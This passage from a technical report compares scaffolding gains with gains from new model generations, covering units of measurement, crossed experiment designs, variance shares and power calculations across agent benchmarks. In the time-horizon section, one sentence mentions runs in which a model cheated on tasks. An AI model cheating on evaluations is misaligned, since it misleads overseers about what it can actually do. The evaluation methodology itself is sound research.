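In the middle of the scale, percentage points and logits give almost the same ratio between the two gains. The invented models from the first section had a scaffolding gain of 7 points (48% to 55%) and a generational gain of 14 (48% to 62%), a ratio of 0.50. In logits the gains are 0.28 and 0.57, a ratio of 0.49.

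*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it costs to run models on benchmarks, uses the logit for two reasons. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100%, and earlier work found that they follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve as training compute grows. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of logits, but it adds many percentage points in the middle of the curve and few at the ends.

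Logits work poorly near 0 and 100%. A score of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite logit, and close to either end a single task changes the logit too much. On a test with 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 solved adds about as many logits as going from 50 to 67. A common correction adds half a task to both the successes and the failures before computing the odds. This keeps the logit finite, but an estimate from a small sample is still imprecise. Faulty tasks also distort logits more near the top. If 4% of the tasks are impossible, a model at 95% can gain at most one more percentage point, even though the logit scale has no upper limit.

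A mixture of easy and hard tasks also makes gains look smaller. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A scaffold that adds one logit on every task raises these rates to 96% and 23%. The average rises to 60%, which looks like a gain of only 0.4 logits. A generational gain on the same tasks would shrink similarly, so the mixture distorts the ratio of the two gains less than it distorts either gain.

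### Compute-equivalent gain

A *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Take a model trained with compute C, and measure its score with the technique added. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique:

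compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a smaller model using a technique beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain from the technique. Their main example for scaffolding was LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which explores a tree of possible solutions and tests them. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than tenfold.

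LATS also used about 80 times the inference compute, and GPT-4 got no extra compute in the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues later found on the same benchmark that simple retries could match published scaffolds. Much of the tenfold gain may therefore have come from extra attempts.

The lower bounds also depend on which models existed. On some arithmetic tests, asking Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model to reason step by step improved scores more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so the study gives the gain as about 9, the ratio of their sizes. No PaLM model of intermediate size existed to narrow the estimate.

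Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Epoch AI's summary gives a typical range of 5 to 30. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they cover more than scaffolds, since many of the techniques involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Of the three kinds of scaffold in the study's main table, only agents had enough data for an estimate. Gains also varied with the task. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on factual questions and nothing on translation. Davidson and colleagues point out that the measure fails when a model can't attempt the task without a scaffold, because no amount of training compute would match the scaffold.

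If an analyst knows how fast scores rise with training compute, a gain in points converts directly:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain in points ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

In an invented example, tenfold training compute adds 12 points and a scaffold adds 9. The scaffold is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(9/12), or about 5.6. If the next model adds 15 points, its gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(15/12), or about 17.8. Because these factors multiply when gains add, the two gains should be compared by their exponents. The ratio 0.75 ÷ 1.25 is 0.6, which matches the scaffold adding 60% as many points as the new model. Dividing 5.6 by 17.8 would understate the scaffold's gain as about a third of a generation.

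The exponent also magnifies errors in the estimated gain from compute. If tenfold compute adds 8 points instead of 12, the same scaffold is equivalent to 13 times the compute, and if it adds 16 points, the scaffold is equivalent to 3.7 times the compute.

Nobody outside the companies can supply the numbers this calculation needs for the newest closed models. Epoch AI's 2026 table of models has no training-compute figure for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. Where figures exist, they predict ability poorly across developers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability (150.0 and 149.7), although the estimate of GPT-5's training compute is nearly seven times as large. Grok 4 scores lower than both, although its compute estimate is more than seven times GPT-5's. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates speculative, so errors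 in them could explain some of the mismatch.

Davidson and colleagues assumed that any additional compute would go into more pretraining. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, as MiniMax did for M2.5, and a tenfold increase there may add far more or far fewer points than a tenfold increase in pretraining. The measure still makes sense within a family of open models that differ mainly in size and whose developer has published the training compute.

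### Months of progress

Time is easier to observe than training compute. An analyst can divide the scaffolding gain by the average monthly gain of new models in a fixed scaffold:

months of progress = scaffolding gain ÷ generational gain per month

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments in which bots predict real events, such as a company's quarterly deliveries. Its *FutureEval* equates good scaffolding with about nine months of model progress, but only for a bot that already uses the right model. The figure comes from a review of 11 analyses that Metaculus published in May 2026.

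The scaffolding gain in this estimate comes from the fall 2025 tournament, where the top five bots beat a baseline without their scaffolding by 5 to 11 points per question. Models in the baseline setup were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the scaffolding gain equals 5.6 to 12.2 months of model improvement, and nine months is near the middle of that range.

That 5-to-11-point range covers differences between the five bots but does not allow for luck in choosing them. The top five of 134 entrants probably did somewhat better than they would in a rerun. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus reported 95% confidence intervals averaging about 8.5 points wide for the top ten bots, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 20 equally good bots had errors of that size, the best five would score about 2.6 points above their true level on average. Subtracting 2.6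 from the middle of the range, 8 points, leaves 5.4 points, or six months. This correction is rough because nobody knows how many bots were in contention. A better method is to pick the top bots on one set of questions and score them on another, as Metaculus did in spring 2026 when it chose a bot team to compare with human professionals.

The budgets did not match either. A baseline bot typically runs an internet search, makes five forecasts with one short prompt and submits a combination of them. Prize-winning bots in the fall tournament averaged about 28 model calls per question. The figure of nine months is therefore closer to the gain when each bot uses its own budget than to the gain at a matched budget.

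Extra compute can make a large difference on this task. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at standard and higher reasoning effort with the same prompt, and every model scored better at higher effort. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. That 6.8-point difference isn't directly comparable with the 5 to 11 points, because the scores come from different groups of competitors. Metaculus's *peer score* compares a bot with the others answering the same question, and all the scores on a question sum to zero, so a bot's score can fall just because its rivals improve. Dividing the scaffolding gain by the monthly rate therefore means little unless both use the same field of competitors.

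Later tournaments also make it harder to keep the model fixed. The fall comparison was between bots running GPT-5 and a GPT-5 baseline. In spring 2026, bot makers could switch to newer models during the tournament, while Metaculus's own bots stayed the same. Of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4, whereas the best baseline bot used GPT-5.1. The gap between them therefore reflects both scaffolding and newer models.

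The estimate would have been much smaller a few months earlier. In the second quarter of 2025, a baseline bot running OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold. The best simple baseline bot then fell to 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 the following spring. After surveying 39 developers from the fall tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses a frontier model. Part of that is inevitable, because the choice of model accounts for less of the difference between bots when their models are similar. Nine months is a reasonable rough estimate of the scaffolding gain for the best forecasting bots of late 2025 at their own budgets. It probably overstates the gain at a matched budget, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in coding or mathematics.

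### A capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is less sensitive to the quirks of a single test, and its trend over time can be used to convert points into months. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

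The index also includes a natural comparison between extra inference compute and a new release, because OpenAI sells some models in a "Pro" version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". The description omits how many attempts run in parallel and how the setting combines them. Since the weights are the same, the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro comes from scaffolding and extra compute together.

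In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.4 scores 156.2, GPT-5.5 scores 158.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3. The Pro setting adds 2.7 points to GPT-5.5, slightly more than the 2.4 points gained between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, 2.7 points corresponds to about 2.3 months. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 165.9, and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro from 158.4 to 170.3. The models share benchmarks and a scale, so their errors are probably correlated, and the difference may be more certain than the overlap suggests. The table alone isn't enough to work out by how much.

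The table that accompanies Epoch AI's trend has slightly different estimates for the same models, and it allows the same comparison for five pairs:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain from Pro | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

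With these estimates, the Pro setting adds 3.0 points to GPT-5.5, and moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 adds 2.2. The ratio of the Pro gain to the release gain therefore rises from 1.1 to 1.4, even though the models haven't changed. The gain from Pro appears to grow over time, but OpenAI may also have increased the compute that Pro uses.

The comparison does not hold compute constant. Pro uses more compute than the standard version, whereas OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 needs significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same Codex tasks. The gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 might look larger if both models used the same amount of compute. The index can't show whether it would, because it gives each model one score for all levels of reasoning effort. The first table therefore lists GPT-5.5 at 158.6 for both low and extra-high effort.

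The trend used for the conversion, 14 points a year, also includes some of the gain from extra compute that the analyst wants to compare with model progress, because five of the 13 models that set the record in the reasoning series are Pro versions of OpenAI models. The index rose by about 12 points a year between the standard versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead in the trend table is worth 3.0 months instead of 2.6.

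### Time horizons

Since a time horizon is a length of task, a gain in it is a multiple. If a scaffold raises the horizon from H₀ to H₁, then

months of progress = doubling time in months × log₂(H₁ ÷ H₀)

The doubling time is how long new models take to double the time horizon. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate was 25 times GPT-4's. That is 4.6 doublings in about 29 months, or one every 6.2 months. Measured in doublings, a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would provide about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

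A gain in logits can be converted into a gain in horizon because evaluators estimate horizons by fitting a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by 0.6 logits. A scaffold that adds 0.41 logits on every task, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 60%, then lengthens the horizon by a factor of 2^(0.41/0.6), or about 1.6. That equals 2.7 months of progress if horizons double every four months, and 4.1 months if they double every six. The doubling time should therefore come from recent models and the same set of tasks.

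The unit becomes unreliable when the tasks are too easy for the models. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Suppose a new scaffold raises an old model's horizon from 6 to 9 hours, and the next model's horizon is "at least 16 hours". Measured from 6 hours, the scaffolding gain is 0.58 doublings and the generational gain is at least 1.42, so the ratio of the first to the second is at most 0.41. Estimates also depend on whether runs in which the model cheated count as successes.

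### Cost at a fixed score

A buyer may care less about the highest score than about how cheaply a system reaches a particular one. The gain is then the horizontal gap between the two systems' score curves, measured as a ratio of costs. To convert it into months, the analyst needs the factor by which new models and falling prices reduce that cost each year:

months of progress = 12 × ln(cost ratio) ÷ ln(yearly price factor)

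Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated this factor from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model had used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price of a given score changes. Among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, that price fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, based on only 19 models, was similar but much less certain. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

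If a scaffold reaches the same score for a third of the cost, the saving equals 8.2 months of price declines when prices fall fivefold a year and 5.7 months when they fall tenfold. The conversion varies even more with the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the same saving could equal anywhere from about 4 to about 25 months. At the main estimates of fivefold and tenfold, the 100-fold cost differences in the most extreme cases on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would equal two to three years, though they reflect a poorly suited baseline scaffold more than progress.

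Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to better models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied open models, whose prices should contain little profit, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They found a remaining improvement of about threefold a year. At that rate, cutting the cost to a third is equivalent to about a year of technical progress. This lower rate is appropriate for an analyst comparing the engineering gains from scaffolding and models, while the market trend is appropriate for a buyer. Either way, the prices for both systems need to come from the same day, because providers change the prices of existing models.

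Higher spending also affects conversions based on scores. Reaching a given score became cheaper, but running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. To estimate how much of the progress was associated with higher spending, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues fitted the logit of the score against time, then added the cost of running the benchmark as a second variable. Adding cost reduced the estimated yearly improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, and by much less on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. This is a correlation, and expensive models may also be better for other reasons.

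The result still matters when converting a matched-budget scaffolding gain into months. Suppose scores on a test rise by one logit a year overall, but by half a logit a year at constant cost. A scaffold that adds 0.25 logits at a matched budget then equals three months of progress on the overall trend, or six months on the constant-cost trend. The six-month figure is the consistent one because both gains are measured at fixed cost.

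### Choosing a unit

Logits, reported alongside percentage points, are the safest unit for calculating the ratio of the two gains in one experiment, because neither unit requires a trend from outside the experiment. The other units suit wider comparisons, provided the analyst reports the original scores and the conversion rate.

| Question | Unit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| How many more tasks will the system solve on this test? | Percentage points | Scores not close to 0 or 100% |
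| Does a scaffold help a weak and a strong model equally? | Logits | Enough tasks to measure scores near the ends |
| How much more training would match the scaffold? | Compute-equivalent gain | A model family with known training compute and similar training methods |
| How long until new models match the scaffold's gain? | Months of progress | A recent trend from the same test, with comparable budgets |
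| How do whole systems compare across many tests? | Capability index | A difference larger than the index's uncertainty |
| How much longer are the tasks the agent can complete? | Time horizon | Horizons within the range of the test's tasks |
| Which system does a given job most cheaply? | Cost at a fixed score | Both systems reach the score, with prices from the same day |

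## Designing and analysing a model-by-scaffold experiment

Even in a common unit, two gains are hard to compare if they come from experiments with different tasks, budgets or graders. A *crossed* design avoids this by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Both gains then come from one set of scores, which also shows how much the scaffold's effect depends on the model.

### Running the experiment

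The smallest crossed design has two models and two scaffolds, giving four combinations, or *cells*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues treat this as the minimum for deciding whether a gain came from the model or the scaffold. They would keep the task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules the same in all four cells.

Measuring a generational gain requires successive releases from one model line, such as two Claude Opus models. A third release would show whether the result holds for more than one generational step. The scaffolds would normally be a simple baseline loop and the richer scaffold under study.

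Every cell needs the same budget per task, and the budget has to be large enough for the slowest scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 in a corrected version of the test lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, which the audit attributes to the time limit. An experimenter who used only the short limit would have credited Codex with a gain that Terminus-2 could match with more time.

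Each cell also needs several runs of every task, because the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four scaffolds with three or four models on each of six benchmarks, four times per task. With MiniMax M3 in OpenCode, an average run solved 62.8% of 45 SWE-bench tasks, but 82.2% of the tasks were solved in at least one of the four runs. A team that reported the first measure for one scaffold and the second for another could find a 19-point gain even if the two scaffolds were identical. The score for each cell should therefore be the average over all its runs.

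Running the cells in a mixed order, instead of finishing one before starting the next, spreads the effects of changes over time about equally across all the cells. For example, a provider may update a model or respond slowly for a week during the experiment.

Before the first run, the team should write down its main comparison, the scaffold versions, the budget, the number of runs and the rules for discarding crashed runs. It should also record a prediction, for instance that the scaffold will add 5 points to the old model and 3 to the new one. A crossed experiment offers many comparisons to choose from afterwards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' design has four scaffolds for each of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, which allows 132 pairwise comparisons between scaffolds. If scaffolds made no difference, about seven of these would still be significant at the 5% level. A dated prediction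 lets readers tell the comparison the team planned from one it noticed later.

### Separating the effects

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write the score of model m in scaffold h on run r as a sum of five terms:

score(m, h, r) = grand mean + model effect(m) + scaffold effect(h) + interaction(m, h) + error(m, h, r)

The invented models from the first section can show what the terms mean. Their scores at budget 4 were:

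| | Plain loop | Scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 48 | 55 | 51.5 |
| New model | 62 | 66 | 64 |
| Average | 55 | 60.5 | 57.75 |

The *grand mean* is the average of all four cells, 57.75.

The *model effect* is a model's average minus the grand mean. It is −6.25 points for the old model and +6.25 for the new one. The generational gain, averaged over the two scaffolds, is the difference between these two effects, 12.5 points.

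The *scaffold effect* is calculated the same way. It is −2.75 for the plain loop and +2.75 for the richer scaffold, so the average scaffolding gain is 5.5 points.

The *interaction* is the part of a cell's average that the first three terms don't account for. For the new model in the richer scaffold, those terms add up to 57.75 + 6.25 + 2.75 = 66.75, but the model scored 66, so the interaction in that cell is −0.75. The interaction would be zero in every cell if the richer scaffold added the same number of points to both models. The scaffold adds 7 points to the old model and 4 to the new one, and the simplest way to report the interaction is as that 3-point difference.

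The *error* is the difference between a single run and the average for its cell. With only one run per cell, the analyst can't separate error from interaction.

An interaction can be much larger than 3 points. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. Based on the averages in the results, Qwen3.8-27B should have scored about 50 in the Goose scaffold, but it scored 25.9, an interaction of about −24 points. The study ran each combination once, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of that size across 274 tasks.

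An interaction can also reverse a ranking. On Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex, but MiniMax M3 won 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. Switching from Codex to OpenCode raised MiniMax M3's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4. On LOCA-bench, the test with very long contexts, the same switch lowered MiniMax M3's score from 87% to 21%. Averaging over models or benchmarks would hide these differences, so an analyst should first report the scaffolding gain for each model on each benchmark.

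### Analysing paired differences

Because all the cells contain the same tasks, the analyst can compare them task by task, after averaging each task's runs within each cell. On each task, the scaffolding gain is the scaffold average minus the plain-loop average, and the generational gain is the new model's average minus the old model's. Averaging these differences over all tasks gives the overall gains. The interaction is the new model's scaffolding gain minus the old model's, also calculated for each task and then averaged.

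A *bootstrap* can then estimate how much the results depend on which tasks were in the test. The analyst draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing some tasks to appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its runs from every cell, which preserves the pairing. The analyst recalculates the gains, repeats the process many times (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions), and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure works for the ratio of the two gains, unless the generational gain is near zero in many of the samples.

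Intervals like these often show that an apparent winner is not clearly ahead. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five scaffolds on four kinds of medical task. The 95% interval for the best scaffold's lead over the runner-up excluded zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the best scaffold was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B.

The analyst should also record how each run ended. On two of the four kinds of medical task, Wang and colleagues compared how often each scaffold produced a gradable answer. For the same model, this rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that the agent answered in every scaffold, the scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of a scaffolding gain on such tasks would therefore come from producing a gradable answer at all, which the average score alone wouldn't show.

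### How many tasks the experiment needs

METR's 2024 scores show how large an experiment has to be. June 2023 GPT-4 solved 30% of 195 tasks in the basic scaffold and 38% in the best one. Suppose for simplicity that all tasks had equal weight and that the two agents had worked on separate sets of 195 tasks. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 195 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 195) ≈ 0.048

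Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±9.4 points. The interval for the 8-point gain would run from about −1 to +17 points, so the scaffold may have had no effect.

An experiment has 80% *power* if it has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of the stated size. For a gain of 8 points, the number of tasks in each group would have to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 546

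The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. METR would have needed almost three times as many tasks.

Because both agents worked on the same tasks, a paired analysis needs fewer tasks. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail show no difference, so the uncertainty comes mostly from tasks that only one agent solves. If d is the share of such tasks and g is the gain, both as fractions, the variance of the difference on a single task is d − g². This variance replaces the sum in the second bracket of the formula for n.

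Suppose the better scaffold solves 14% of tasks that the basic one fails, and fails 6% that the basic one solves. The gain is still 8 points, d is 0.20, and the variance is 0.194 instead of 0.446. The table shows the effect of different values of d:

| Tasks that only one agent solves | Margin with 195 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (the agents' results are unrelated) | ±9.4 points | 546 |
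| 30% | ±7.6 points | 360 |
| 20% | ±6.2 points | 237 |
| 12% | ±4.7 points | 139 |

If d had been 20%, an 8-point gain on 195 tasks would have been significant. The two success rates alone do not determine d, so a team planning an experiment has to estimate d from a small trial.

These figures are right only if the tasks are independent, but METR's 195 tasks came from 12 families. If a scaffold helps with one hacking exercise, it probably helps with similar ones. With about 16 tasks per family and a correlation of 0.1 between the differences for tasks in the same family, the variance is multiplied by about 1 + 15 × 0.1, or 2.5. The margin of ±6.2 points then widens to about ±9.8. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole families instead of single tasks, and adding new families narrows the margin more than adding tasks to existing ones.

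Repeated runs reduce only the variance that comes from chance differences between runs on the same task. If that part is 0.14 of the 0.194, running each agent four times per task reduces it to 0.035 and lowers the number of tasks needed from 237 to about 109. However, with two agents, 109 tasks at four runs per agent take 872 runs, while 237 tasks at one run per agent take 474. New tasks are therefore a better use of money than repeats unless suitable tasks are scarce.

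Interactions are much harder to detect than gains. An interaction is the difference between two gains, so if the gains vary independently from task to task, its variance is twice that of a single gain. Interactions are also usually smaller than gains, and halving an effect quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. In the example where 237 tasks were enough to detect an 8-point gain, detecting a 4-point interaction would take about 1,900. Many experiments large enough to show that a scaffold works are therefore far too small to show that it works better with one model than another.

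### Studies that disagree about model and scaffold

Several research teams have gone on to ask whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in scores, and their answers conflict.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that the model mattered much more than the scaffold. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in Terminus-2 and in its own developer's scaffold. In a regression that adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. But the models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, whereas all four scaffolds were capable general-purpose systems. The commercial scaffolds also ran only with their own developers' models,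 so the study can't show how well Codex, for example, would work with a Claude model.

*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) found that choosing the best scaffold gained about as much on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds suited some models better than others. Guo and colleagues examined the benchmark's public leaderboard and also rejected the idea that scaffolds alone explain the scores. In Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding comparison with fixed prompts and budgets, the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026).

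Gundlach and colleagues used a two-step regression to compare how much of the variation in Holistic Agent Leaderboard scores models and scaffolds explained. They first predicted the logit of each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). They then added either the model or the scaffold, and adding the scaffold improved the prediction more.

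That method may favour scaffolds. Stronger models tend to cost more, so adjusting for cost can remove part of a better model's advantage. Most scaffolds on the leaderboard also run on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit a scaffold's effect to that benchmark, while it gives each model a single effect across all benchmarks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard task by task without adjusting for cost, and found a probability of about 50% that scaffolds varied more than models. The finding that scaffolds matter more than models on this leaderboard therefore depends on how the analyst treats cost and benchmarks.

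Wang and colleagues' medical study paired every model with every scaffold, giving 25 combinations, and ran each of 107 tasks three times per combination. Models accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, scaffolds for 12%, the interaction between them for another 12%, and differences between runs for 18%. The proportions varied with the kind of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, scaffolds accounted for 25%, or 40% with the interaction included.

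Zhang, Xu and colleagues report the other extreme. In their nine cells, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models (18.5 against 2.4 squared points). Each cell has only two runs of 100 tasks. If two runs of the same agent disagree on 14% of tasks, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.3 among three equally good models. The measured variance across models may therefore be almost entirely noise, in which case there would be little reason to expect a ratio near 7.8 in other experiments.

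### Why the shares depend on the systems in the study

Three models from Harness-Bench are enough to reproduce most of this disagreement. The table gives their average scores in Claude Code and in Nanobot, another of the seven scaffolds:

| Model | Claude Code | Nanobot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 66.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5 | 64.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0 | 52.2 | 6.8 |

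With two models and two scaffolds, the variance due to each factor is proportional to the square of the average difference between its two levels. For Sol and Luna, the scaffolds differ by an average of 5.05 points and the models by 2.05. The squares are 25.5 and 4.2, and the interaction is close to zero, so the scaffold accounts for 25.5 ÷ 29.7, or 86%, of the variance.

If Gemma replaces Luna, the scaffolds differ by 5.95 points and the models by 13.45. The squared differences are 35.4 and 180.9, the interaction adds 0.7, and the scaffold's share falls to 16%. Claude Code's advantage over Nanobot grows slightly, from about 5 to 6 points, but a reader who saw only the shares would conclude that scaffolds dominate with Luna and hardly matter with Gemma.

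The choice of scaffolds has the same effect. In Hermes, another scaffold in the study, Sol scored 71.2 and Luna 68.0. If Hermes replaces Nanobot in the comparison of Sol and Luna, the scaffold's share drops from 86% to 11%.

Wang and colleagues' results changed in the same way when they left out some of their models. For the questions about long patient histories, the variance across scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance across models when they included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only three. The tasks and scaffolds were the same in both calculations.

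This explains much of the conflict between the studies. Shi and colleagues included very weak and very strong models, so models had a larger effect than scaffolds. Scaffolds had the larger effect in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' study because the models they chose were nearly equal in strength. Gundlach and colleagues' data include the poorly suited general-purpose scaffold, which makes the differences between scaffolds large.

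None of these shares measures a generational gain. Sol and Luna both belong to the GPT-5.6 series, and Gemma-4-31B is a smaller model from another developer, so the differences between them are weak evidence of progress over time. The larger studies also mix developers, model sizes and release dates. Comparing the gain from a scaffold with the gain from a new generation requires an experiment with successive models from one line.

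Even with suitable models, a variance share differs from the ratio of the two gains because it uses their squares. In the invented example, the average scaffolding gain was 5.5 points and the average generational gain was 12.5, so the ratio of the gains is 0.44 but the ratio of the variances is only 0.19. An analyst who has the scores should therefore report the gains themselves and the difference between the two models' scaffolding gains.

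### When more scaffolds help more than more tasks

A team may want to claim that a new model is better in general, not only in the scaffolds the team tested. Hardy and colleagues examined how well existing leaderboards support such claims. They measured *reliability*, the share of the relevant variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models.

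The two sets of figures differ because of the interaction. When someone is choosing a complete agent, a scaffold that happens to suit its model is a real advantage. When someone is ranking models, the same advantage is a source of error, since it may disappear in another scaffold. For rankings of models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues use

reliability = M ÷ (M + MT ÷ t + MS ÷ s + E ÷ (t × s))

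Here M is the variance between models, MT the interaction between models and tasks, MS the interaction between models and scaffolds, and E the remaining variance. The experiment has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t, but it leaves MS ÷ s unchanged. If M and MS are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks the team adds. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.80.

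Most benchmarks on the leaderboard have only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any model ranking by at most 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. With so few scaffolds, the model-by-scaffold interaction is also hard to estimate. On the same test, their measure of agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

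Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. A pair of models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved from one scaffold to the other, compared with 50% if the order had nothing to do with the model.

Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks also helps if the claim is about agent work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same number of tasks, would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full costs more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost roughly $8,100 and still give a reliability of 0.71.

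These projections concern rankings of many models, so they don't give the sample size for comparing one old model with one new one. They do help in deciding how to divide the budget between tasks and scaffolds. A team that will use only one scaffold should add more tasks, because the interaction with other scaffolds doesn't affect its result. If the team wants to claim a generational gain that holds across scaffolds, a third or fourth scaffold would probably help more than several hundred extra tasks.

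## Testing whether scaffolding gains shrink in newer models

A scaffold could plausibly add less to each new model, or more. According to the *shrinkage hypothesis*, scaffolds mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, such as losing track of a plan or stopping too early, so stronger models gain less because they have fewer of them. According to the *growth hypothesis*, scaffolds mostly provide resources, such as tools, memory and subagents, and stronger models gain more because they use them better. With each generation, results from a simple loop would come closer to a model's full ability if the shrinkage hypothesis is right, and fall further short of it if the growth hypothesis is right.

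### What result would tell them apart

The interaction is the new model's scaffolding gain minus the old model's. A negative value supports the hypothesis that gains shrink, and a positive value supports the hypothesis that they grow. In the invented example from the first section, the interaction was −3 points. The gain also fell in logits, from 0.28 to 0.17, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on the unit. The conclusion often does depend on the unit when scores are near the top of the scale, so the tasks have to leave both models room to improve.

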